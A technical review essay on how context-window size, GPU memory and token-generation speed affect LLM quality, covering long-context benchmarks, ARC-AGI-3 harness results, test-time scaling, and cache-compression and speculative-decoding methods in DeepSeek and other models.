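A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020. OpenAI offered 128K with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and Google offered a million with Gemini 1.5 Pro a few months later. Most leading models since then have stayed at or below about a million. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a window of 1.05 million, according to the software vendor Beam AI. Google offered two million in 2024 but returned to one million with Gemini 2.5, and Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout in 2025.

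In the same period, the memory of NVIDIA's leading GPU more than tripled. Providers could have used the extra memory for longer contexts, larger models or more users per machine.

A longer window can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares short- and long-window versions of the same models, with windows of 4K and 128K tokens for Microsoft's Phi-3 and 8K and 65K for the open OLMo 3 family. The long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. In a separate experiment with models trained on texts of different lengths, accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to fall once the training texts exceeded 2K tokens. These models are all small by current standards, and large developers may have training methods that avoid the loss. But more memory would not prevent the loss, because it arises in training.

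### Scores on longer texts

Researchers usually test a context window by holding the task fixed and lengthening the text around it. NVIDIA researchers did this in 2024 with a set of tests called RULER. Only about half of the models advertised as handling at least 32K tokens performed well at 32K.

A year later, Adobe researchers made the search harder with NoLiMa, in which the question and the relevant sentence share almost no words, so a model has to connect them by meaning. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with a short text but only 69.7% with 32K tokens, a quarter of its advertised context window.

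Frontier models have since come close to the maximum score on part of RULER, so Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced its tasks on collecting scattered facts with harder ones in *ATLAS*. They tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8K to a million tokens, on tasks that included finding a passage, answering questions, understanding code and remembering a long conversation. The overall score fell by an average of 24.3% when they raised the top of the range from 128K to a million tokens.

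That average understates the decline, because a third of the overall score comes from tasks that Huang and colleagues did not lengthen. The table therefore shows only the combined score for retrieval, collecting scattered facts and multi-step reasoning. Each column averages scores over a range of lengths. The second column mostly reflects texts longer than 128K, which account for nearly 90% of its wider range.

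| Model | Average score, 8K–128K | Average score, 8K–1M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 65.4 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.4 | 58.4 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 | 31% |

Some of the losses occur because the ATLAS software cuts out the middle of any text longer than a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts 200K tokens, and its overall score drops from 66.4 at 128K to 54.4 at 256K. Opus 4.6 accepts a million tokens, so part of its advantage probably comes from its larger window, which lets it read the whole text.

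Gemini 3.1 Pro also accepts a million tokens, but its average retrieval score falls from 85.0 to 49.7 when the tested range extends to that length. The passages it needed were almost always in its context and it still missed many of them, so more memory would not have helped.

Other tasks need only part of a long text. The longest ATLAS texts did not fit in GPT-5.2's 400K-token window, but the model still averaged 98 out of 100 across all lengths on learning to classify items from labelled examples. Losing some examples evidently does little harm when the rest contain the same information.

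Answers to questions about documents also get worse well inside the advertised context window. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32K and 128K tokens and finds a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5 points. On questions about things the documents never mention, Llama 4 Scout made up an answer 44% of the time at 32K and 52% at 128K, although 128K is little more than 1% of the window Meta advertised.

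#### Whether the gap is closing

For retrieval, the newest models can use nearly all of their advertised context. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on long synthetic conversations that contain eight nearly identical requests. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256K to 512K tokens and 73.8% on those of 512K to a million. Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they continue the trend Huang and colleagues found between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

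Models whose attention reads only selected parts of the context may retrieve information from much longer contexts. *MSA* (2026) reports that scores on its question-answering test fell by only 8.8% as the context grew from 16K to 100 million tokens.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic texts of 128K tokens. Several of them did well on the basic version of the tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder. The texts stayed the same length, so the limit was how well the models could use them.

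### Tracking changes and learning from examples

Retrieval is only one use of a long context. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) also tests state tracking and pattern learning. In state tracking, a model works out the result of a long series of changes. One task is to follow balls as someone swaps the cups that cover them. In pattern learning, a model infers a tendency from many examples, and one task is to predict a particular chess player's next move from a record of earlier games.

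Yen and colleagues tested 30 models, but not GPT-6 Astra. At 512K tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the other commercial models had almost perfect scores on recall. On three of the tracking tasks, which involved cups, piles of coins and orders on a stock exchange, these models often did no better than naive strategies such as guessing, and some did worse. Among the open models, some scores on the new tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8K and 128K tokens.

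The decline in pattern learning is more surprising than the decline in tracking, because a longer record contains more examples and should improve predictions. Some models' predictions did improve at first, but their scores fell as the context grew further.

A larger KV cache would not make these state-tracking tasks easier, because they require very little memory. The positions of a few balls take up a few bytes however long the game lasts, and a short computer program could track the balls without error. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code because many real tasks are too loosely structured for it.

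The difficulty seems to be the number of sequential steps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so for a long chain of swaps it has to write intermediate results into its context. Many of the models tried this but ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

Yen and colleagues varied that allowance for the open models that reason before they answer. Raising it from 8K to 16K tokens improved some scores, but raising it to 32K brought no further gain. Even 32K is too little to test the method fully, because a model that writes out every swap in a 128K-token game could need a similar number of tokens to do so. Writing 100,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second and under two minutes at 1,000. Tracking swaps without code may therefore depend more on speed than on memory capacity.

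### Software that manages the context

A system can work on more text than fits in its context window if software selects what to keep in it. In compaction, the model summarizes the conversation when the window is nearly full and continues from the summary. Other systems save notes or whole documents as files and search them later. Recursive language models, a method from 2025, keep the input in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the input and calls copies of itself to read selected parts, so no single call needs a very long context.

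These methods can lose information. According to OpenAI, a summary may leave out why an attempted fix failed or how a component behaves. Its coding tool Codex therefore lets Astra keep notes between context windows and search earlier windows. This option is experimental, but OpenAI plans to make it the default.

#### The ARC-AGI-3 comparison

The clearest evidence on context management comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying moves. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. Software called a harness shows the game to the model and carries out its moves.

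In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a list of past moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries.

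OpenAI then ran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. The new harness had a limit of 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, but the two limits are nearly equal because each character of a game grid takes about one token.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports an independent comparison with the newer model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management.

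The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings. The table lists the scores at every setting and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
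| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Keeping its earlier reasoning raised Astra's score by at least 35 percentage points at every effort setting. With the standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, but when it kept its earlier reasoning, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort. A model that can consult its previous conclusions has less to work out at each move, so better memory replaced some of the reasoning.

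In the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, the runs with OpenAI's context management were also about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. That is a larger speedup than most fast modes provide, and it did not require a faster chip.

The comparison does not directly test the effect of hardware, because only the software changed. In the July test, both harnesses limited the history to about 175,000 tokens, but OpenAI has tested the same model on million-token contexts, so enough memory for a much longer history was already available. Astra's score with the better harness is also too close to 100% for these games to show any benefit from additional memory.

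The gain also does not measure the value of memory in general, because OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and a harness that removes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to keep good notes might lose less. OpenAI also changed two settings together, so its results do not separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of compaction.

This connects to hardware indirectly, because the history has to stay in memory while the model plays. In a model like Llama 3 405B, the cache for 175,000 tokens would take about 45 GB at one byte per value, or 90 GB at two. An operator short of memory would have to move the cache elsewhere between moves or shorten the history.

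Other systems did well on the same games by giving the model tools. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, self-reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with a harness that let it run shell commands and search files. The model's official score is 30.16%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry from Tufa Labs in which a small open model stored the state of the game in Python variables and wrote code to examine it. Unlike a summary, a program's variables can hold exact information for as long as necessary without taking up context.

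### A better answer or the same answer sooner

Faster generation can deliver the same answer sooner. It can also improve an answer if the model uses the saved time to reason further, check its work or try again. OpenAI's fast mode for Astra, with up to twice the speed at twice the price, gives customers answers sooner. Whether it also gives them better answers depends on how much additional tokens help.

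A model can use additional tokens for one longer chain of reasoning or for several attempts in parallel. If the hardware can run the attempts at the same time, they take little longer than one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a study of such methods, points out that more tokens do not necessarily improve the result with either approach.

#### One long chain or many attempts

In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025), Kim, Shin and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, compared the two approaches on 50 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. One AI agent, Reflexion, answers, criticises its own answer and tries again. The other, LATS, explores several lines of reasoning and chooses among them.

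| Model and agent | Accuracy | Time per question | GPU energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 s | 348 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 s | 158 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 s | 42 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 s | 23 Wh |

With the larger model, LATS was more accurate and took less than half the time and energy. For comparison, an ordinary chatbot reply from the same model used 2.55 watt-hours.

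Reflexion and LATS differ in more than parallelism, so the table alone doesn't show that parallel attempts caused the improvement. The sample of 50 questions is also small, so a difference of 15 percentage points is only seven or eight questions. Kim and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with LATS alone. When they had it explore 16 branches at each step instead of 1, accuracy rose by 14.4 points and the average time fell by 196 seconds. The additional branches helped the agent reach a good answer in fewer rounds.

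With LATS, the smaller model came within two points of the 70B model while running on one GPU instead of eight. On this task, parallel search made up for most of the difference in model size, and so for most of the memory that the larger model's weights occupy. This is another reason to be careful about hardware requirements.

Parallel search suits ordinary GPUs because one read of the weights can serve all the branches. Each branch needs memory for its cache, but branches that begin the same way can share the cache for that beginning. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, sharing cut the memory used for caches by about half, averaged across agents. An operator with plenty of memory but slow token generation can therefore get good answers quickly on tasks that suit parallel search.

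How far a single long chain gets in a given time depends on speed, and the returns from extending it diminish. Kim and colleagues found that Reflexion gained 4 points of accuracy when its time per question rose from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds. A later gain of the same size, starting from 56 seconds, took another 269.5 seconds. A user willing to wait only 56 seconds would therefore need a system almost six times as fast to get that later gain, and the search tool would have to speed up along with the model.

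#### Reasoning effort in newer models

The models in the KAIST comparison date from 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. Extra reasoning still doesn't help reliably. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites a finding from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) likewise finds that sampling more candidate actions at every step gives inconsistent gains for agents that use a web browser. It proposes using extra computation only on steps where the candidates disagree.

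More reasoning can also help a great deal. With the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model still has something to work out. Faster generation is most valuable on such tasks, because a long chain of reasoning that improves the answer is useful only if someone is able to wait for it.

Better models can also save more time than faster chips do. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and scores 72.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes and scores 65.7%. Because Astra is also more accurate, its advantage can't come only from giving the same answers faster.

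### Tasks with a deadline

When a task has a fixed deadline, a late answer counts as a wrong one. Speed then affects quality directly.

Robots are the clearest case of faster generation improving results, because objects keep moving while the model computes. The 2024 OpenVLA paper tested a 7-billion-weight model for robot arms at three levels of numerical precision. The 16-bit version succeeded in about 71% of trials. The 8-bit version succeeded in 58%, and the extra work of converting numbers limited it to 1.2 actions a second on the test GPU. The 4-bit version ran at 3 actions a second and succeeded in 72%. Lost precision can't explain why the 8-bit version did worse than the 4-bit one, and the paper attributes the 8-bit version's failures to its slow reactions.

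Software can be the limiting factor at such low speeds, as it was for the 8-bit version. Making the model faster also stops helping once it keeps up with the robot's control system, which in this case needed five actions a second.

For a voice assistant, the wait before the first word matters more than the speed of the words that follow. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or less than four tokens a second, and even a slow service generates tokens faster than that. But people in conversation usually respond within a fraction of a second. If an assistant has one second to reason before it speaks, it can write 50 tokens on a service that generates 50 a second and 750 on OpenAI's Ultrafast service. Faster generation could therefore improve spoken answers as well as speed them up, if a few hundred tokens of reasoning make them better. This calculation leaves out the time for speech recognition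 and for reading the prompt.

In cyber defence, the time available to repair a flaw depends on how quickly an attacker can exploit it. OpenAI reports that Astra could exploit 39% of a set of recent software vulnerabilities to run code of its choice, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These success rates were measured without a time limit, so they don't show whether faster token generation would let a defender repair a flaw first. Attackers may also buy the same fast service, which would reduce the benefit to defenders.

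Waiting for tools also limits the time that faster generation can save. *Timely Machine* (2026) divides an agent's total time into time spent generating tokens and time spent waiting for tools to respond. If a company's test suite runs for ten minutes, an agent that writes the code in ten seconds instead of two minutes finishes only 15% sooner. In Cerebras's test of Ultrafast, whole tasks also sped up less than token generation did.

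### Whether faster generation shortens reinforcement learning

AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Then the next round begins with the new weights.

Faster generation can shorten each round, but training depends more on total output than on the speed of any one attempt. The attempts are independent, so an operator can generate thousands in large batches on ordinary GPUs.

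The longest attempt is an exception because the next round normally waits for it to finish. An attempt of 64K tokens takes about 22 minutes at 50 tokens a second and less than 90 seconds at 750. At the slower speed, if every other attempt finished within five minutes, most of the GPUs would be idle for the remaining 17. Engineers can avoid some of the wait by starting the next round early, but the attempts that finish late then come from an older version of the model.

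The gain is also limited because grading and adjusting the weights take time. If generation takes 80% of a round, making it ten times as fast makes the whole round only 3.6 times as fast. Training would speed up less for agents that run slow tools during it.

A chip like the Taalas HC1, whose weights are built into its circuits, can't generate these attempts because the weights change every round. A Groq or Cerebras system can load new weights but has little memory for the caches of thousands of simultaneous attempts. These are calculations. A direct test would need to train the same model with fast and slow generation and compare the training time and the results.

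### Where memory or speed is the binding limit

The evidence that memory limits quality is strongest for tasks where the relevant text doesn't fit in the context window and the system can't tell in advance which parts it will need. Claude Opus 4.5 became less accurate on ATLAS once the texts no longer fit in its window. Coding agents may face the same limit on services with small windows, such as Cerebras, which allowed 128K tokens.

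Gemini 3.1 Pro missed passages that were already in its context, and models lost track of a few cups, so memory was not the limit in either case. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's context management removed most of the difficulty without a larger context window. If such software keeps improving, the same amount of memory will support more work on long tasks, although people may also run more of these tasks as they become cheaper.

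Speed clearly limits quality only in tasks like robot control, where the situation changes while the model computes. It may also limit quality in voice conversation and in long chains of dependent steps, if more reasoning improves the answer. For most other work, the experiments show that faster generation saves time, which may be worth paying for, but they don't show that it improves the answer. Tasks that allow parallel attempts benefit more from memory to hold many caches at once than from a faster single stream.

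None of these experiments measures how results change as an operator adds memory to the same system. In a newspaper column, Lee (2026) calls for a measure of memory's marginal productivity, such as how many more users an operator can serve with additional HBM, or how much faster it can serve them. That would help investors decide how much memory to buy. The test would also have to include the accuracy of completed tasks to show whether more memory improves the work.

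## Experiments with models that need less memory or fewer steps

Developers can get longer contexts and faster output from existing chips by changing the model. Some changes shrink the KV cache, the stored keys and values that a model reads for every new token. Others let the model produce several tokens in one pass through its layers. Several of these methods are in commercial use, and the largest memory savings match what a decade of chip progress would bring.

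### Sharing keys and values

Multi-query attention gives all the attention heads in a layer one shared set of keys and values, instead of a set each. That cuts the cache of a layer with 128 heads to 1/128 of its size, with some loss of quality. Grouped-query attention, in which a few heads share each set, preserves most of the quality, according to Patel and Singh. At 128K tokens and two bytes per value, Llama 2 7B, which gives each head its own set, would need 68.7 GB of cache. Llama 3 8B has eight shared sets per layer and needs 17.2 GB.

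DeepSeek's latent attention, introduced in 2024, goes further by storing one short list of numbers per token in each layer, called a latent vector. Every head derives its own keys and values from this vector, which the model learns to compress and expand during training. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the vector has 576 numbers per layer in DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek-V3 uses the same design with 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, each token takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes.

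Llama 3.1 405B takes 516,096 bytes per token at the same precision, or 7.3 times as much. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two figures. Latent attention accounts for only part of the difference, because Llama also has about twice as many layers. Per layer, Llama takes 4,096 bytes and DeepSeek-V3 takes 1,152, a ratio of 3.6.

Patel and Singh describe latent attention as comparable in quality to keeping separate keys and values for every head, or better. Most of the evidence comes from small models. Zhao and colleagues explain that full-scale comparisons cost too much, so DeepSeek tests each technique extensively on small models, tunes it briefly on a large one, and then trains the final model once with all the techniques together. This makes it hard to tell what DeepSeek-V3 would have scored with an ordinary cache.

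### Merging tokens and reading only some of them

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that also compress the cache along the length of the text. Their layers alternate between two kinds. The first merges the entries of every few tokens into one, using learned weights. A small scoring network called an indexer then rates the merged entries for relevance to the current token, and attention reads only the highest-rated ones. The second kind merges far more tokens into each entry, and attention reads every entry. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because these usually matter most for the next word.

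Reading only selected entries is called sparse attention. By itself it saves bandwidth and arithmetic but not memory capacity, because every entry must be kept in case a later token needs it. Merging entries saves memory capacity as well as bandwidth and arithmetic.

At a context of a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 10% as much cache and 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used latent attention. The smaller V4-Flash needs 7% as much cache and 10% as much arithmetic. The V4 cache is about 2% as large as that of a typical grouped-query design with eight sets of keys and values at two bytes per value. DeepSeek calculated these figures from the designs.

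### Storing the cache with fewer bits

Lower precision saves memory in any of these designs. DeepSeek-V4 stores most cached numbers in one byte and uses two bytes only for those that encode a token's position, which nearly halves the cache's size.

DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), stores most of its cache using four bits per number. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so every 16 numbers share a scale factor that adjusts those values to the right range. The last stage of training uses rounded numbers so that the model adapts to them. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss in quality. It kept eight bits for the most recent tokens because rounding those to four bits did more harm.

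Including the scale factors, 512 numbers take up 288 bytes instead of the 1,024 they would need at two bytes each, a 3.6-fold reduction. The chip expands the numbers again before it computes with them, so the smaller format reduces how much data is stored and read but not the amount of arithmetic.

### Sharing one cache among layers

V4.1-Flash also shares caches between layers, which explains almost exactly why it needs only 890 bytes per token. The first two of its 40 layers attend only to recent tokens. The next 18 form three groups of six, and each group shares one cache that holds one entry for every two tokens. The last 20 share a single cache with one entry per token. That makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes plus 68 bytes for the indexer, so the total is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

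| Model | Main savings | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | keys and values shared among heads | 516,096 bytes | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent vector | 70,272 bytes | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | merged tokens, mostly 8-bit | about 3,600 bytes | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | caches shared among layers, mostly 4-bit | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

The first two models don't accept a million tokens, so their figures for that length are hypothetical. The figures for the V4 models leave out the uncompressed recent tokens, which take up a fixed amount of memory per user. For V4.1-Flash, this is about 2.6 MB for 128 tokens in 40 layers.

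Bandwidth needs fall even more than capacity needs. To generate one token with a million tokens of context, V4.1-Flash scans about 170 MB of indexer data and then reads 512 entries in each of 38 layers, about 6 MB more. A Rubin GPU could read that in roughly 9 microseconds at full bandwidth, though scattered reads would be slower. Reading a million tokens of DeepSeek-V3's cache would take 3.7 milliseconds. With this design, a long context hardly slows the generation of later tokens.

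V4.1-Flash also needs about an eighth as much storage for idle caches as V4-Flash. DeepSeek keeps these caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours so that returning users don't have to wait for the model to reread their text. When necessary, V4.1-Flash rebuilds the entries for recent tokens by rereading the last 128 tokens. The result is slightly inexact, but DeepSeek found a negligible effect on the answers.

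#### The cost in quality

The loss in quality from all this compression is hard to isolate, because *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares the model with earlier ones that also differ in size and training data. Before final tuning, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test on long documents, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many weights as V4-Flash, and it beat V4-Pro on a broad knowledge test and two coding tests, but on long documents it improved on V4-Flash by only half a point. Its much smaller cache may have limited the gain.

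Results for V4-Pro also conflict. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro surpasses Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of context. In the ATLAS tests by Huang and colleagues, however, V4-Pro's score fell more than Gemini's when the texts reached that length. Neither result separates the effect of the cache from that of the models' other differences.

### Layers with a memory of fixed size

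Developers can also save memory by replacing most of the attention layers with layers that store a table of numbers instead of a separate entry for each token. Each of these layers updates its table with every token it reads, and the table stays the same size however long the text becomes. Zhao and colleagues mention two such designs, Mamba-2 and Lightning Attention, as alternatives to ordinary attention.

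If a layer has 64 heads, each with a table of 128 by 128 numbers, the tables take up 2.1 MB at two bytes per number. That is as much as 512 tokens take up in one layer of Llama 405B's cache. Beyond 512 tokens, the tables are smaller than the cache, and at a million tokens they are about 2,000 times smaller.

But a fixed table can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text. In 2024, NVIDIA researchers and their collaborators compared models with 8 billion weights and found that those built only from Mamba layers did worse than transformers at copying from their context, for example when looking up a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which about 7% of the layers were ordinary attention avoided most of this problem. It averaged 2.65 points higher than a comparable transformer across 12 standard tasks.

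Larger hybrids followed, including Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025), which has three layers with fixed-size memory for every layer of latent attention. The company reported up to 75% less cache, up to six times the output at a million tokens, and better scores than a full-attention model trained the same way. The 75% follows from the design, because only a quarter of the layers need a cache that grows with the text.

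### Speculative decoding

A large model can check several tokens at once in little more time than it takes to write one, because it reads its weights only once for all of them. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens. The large model then processes them all in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own probability for each.

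The large model accepts a drafted token if it gives that token at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a chance equal to its own probability divided by the draft model's. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. This rule makes each possible text exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone, so the method doesn't reduce quality.

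*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) derives how many tokens each pass yields. If the draft has γ tokens and the large model accepts each with the same probability α, the average is:

**tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)**

With four draft tokens, each with an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. At that acceptance rate, the average can't exceed five, however long the draft is.

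Drafting also takes time, so *Sequoia* (2024) gives the speedup as the formula above divided by 1 + γc, where c is the time to draft one token as a share of the time for a large-model pass. If c is 5%, four draft tokens make the model 2.8 times as fast, eight make it 3.1 times as fast, and sixteen only 2.7 times.

#### Predicting several tokens at once

A model can also draft its own tokens through multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module uses the large model's internal results to guess further tokens. DeepSeek-V3's module adds one layer and guesses one token beyond the next. Zhao and colleagues report that the full model accepts 80 to 90% of these guesses and generates text 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass that the formula gives.

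Longer drafts are harder to get right. A module that guesses all positions at once may combine parts of two good continuations into a bad one. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "of course" and "no problem", which can turn into "of problem". Its drafter predicts all positions in parallel and then adjusts each guess to fit the one before it, which takes very little time.

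When DSpark drafted seven tokens at a time for a 4-billion-weight model, the model produced 5.6 tokens per pass on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on ordinary chat. In chat, more words could plausibly come next, so the large model rejects more of the draft. A service can therefore generate code faster than conversation on the same hardware.

DeepSeek then used DSpark with up to five draft tokens in its public V4 service. With total output unchanged, users received tokens 60 to 85% faster from V4-Flash and 57 to 78% faster from V4-Pro than with a one-token draft. If the one-token draft had already made the models 1.8 times as fast, as it did for V3, they would now be about three times as fast as with no draft. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that another developer adopted DSpark for a 285-billion-weight model after finding it faster than predicting three tokens ahead.

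#### When drafting stops helping

On a busy server, every rejected draft token uses computation that could have served another user. DeepSeek previously used one-token drafts because longer ones reduced total output under heavy load. DSpark estimates each draft token's chance of acceptance and checks fewer tokens as more users arrive. Under moderate load, it checks about four to six per user.

When a mixture-of-experts model serves only one user, drafting may save fewer memory reads because each token in a draft may need different experts. If five tokens each picked 8 of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts at random, the model would read about 38 experts per layer instead of 8. Reading nearly five times as many expert weights could cancel the gain from accepting three or four tokens. But neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than random picks would, and a longer pass still spreads the synchronization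 delay over more tokens. The saving in memory reads is more dependable on a server with enough users to need most of the experts anyway.

Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost. The measured speeds of current services already include much of this gain, so that part can't be counted again.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes a whole block of text together. It starts with blanks in every position, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and predicts the rest again in the next pass. Some versions can revise words they have already filled in. If a block of 256 tokens takes 32 passes, the model averages eight tokens per pass.

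Diffusion computes all 256 positions in each pass, so in this example it does 32 times as much arithmetic as a model that writes one token at a time. This adds little time for a single user, because an H100 can process about 295 tokens while it reads the weights. With two users, each pass covers 512 positions, and the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Diffusion is therefore better suited to serving a few users quickly than to serving many cheaply.

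It also makes the KV cache harder to use, because a token's keys and values can change whenever the words around it do. Some designs avoid this by finishing and caching each block before starting the next.

Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion averaged 1,479 tokens a second in May 2025, excluding start-up delay. By Google's measurements, it scored 89.6% on the HumanEval coding test, close to the 90.2% of the conventional Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 40.4%, compared with 56.5% for Flash-Lite. Inception Labs reported about 1,100 tokens a second for its small coding model, Mercury Coder Mini, on H100s. These results are more than a year old and come from small models, so they are weak evidence of how a diffusion model would perform at the size of today's leading models.

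Some speculative decoding also uses diffusion. DSpark's drafter builds on DFlash, a small diffusion model that fills in a block of tokens in one pass. The large model checks every token, so errors in the draft slow generation but don't lower the quality of the output.

### What the savings are worth in years of hardware progress

The memory capacity of NVIDIA's leading GPU grew by 24% a year from the A100 to Rubin, and its bandwidth by 45%. At a constant growth rate, the time hardware would need to match a saving is:

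**years = log(saving) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth)**

| Change | Saving | Yearly growth | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B's 128 heads share 8 sets of keys and values | 16 times less cache | 24% | 12.9 |
| From Llama 405B's cache to DeepSeek-V3's | 7.3 times less | 24% | 9.3 |
| From DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro, at a million tokens | 10 times less | 24% | 10.7 |
| From V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash | 4 times less | 24% | 6.4 |
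| Three of every four layers have a fixed-size memory | up to 4 times less | 24% | 6.4 |
| One-token draft in DeepSeek-V3 | 1.8 times as fast | 45% | 1.6 |
| DSpark instead of a one-token draft | 1.57 to 1.85 times as fast | 45% | 1.2–1.7 |

The results depend heavily on the growth rate. Zhao and colleagues put HBM capacity growth at less than 50% a year. At 50%, a tenfold saving would equal 5.7 years of growth instead of 10.7.

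The memory rows also overstate the gain for a whole machine, because a smaller cache doesn't shrink the weights. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, and DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB of it at one byte per weight. If the cache needed a tenth as much memory per token, the remaining 457 GB could hold ten times as many tokens. Holding that many with the old cache would require about 5,240 GB in total, or 4.6 times the machine's present memory. The saving therefore equals about seven years of growth in memory capacity.

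For speed, the table probably understates the gain because it assumes that speed rises in proportion to bandwidth. Under Epoch AI's rule that speed rises with the cube root of bandwidth, hardware would need three times as long to match each speedup. It would need nearly five years to match the speedup from the one-token draft.

DeepSeek's cache per token shrank 437-fold between its first large model, from late 2023, and V4.1-Flash. At 24% a year, chip memory capacity would take 28 years to grow by the same factor. The cache can't keep shrinking at this pace for long, because another 437-fold reduction would leave two bytes per token, which is about enough to identify the token but not to store its meaning in context.

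### Whether demand for memory falls

Developers may use these savings for longer contexts and larger models, and so buy as much memory as before. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, predicts this. It says that DeepSeek-V3 needs nearly twice the memory of GPT-3 despite its lower precision, that agents will need longer contexts, and that operators will serve more users on each GPU.

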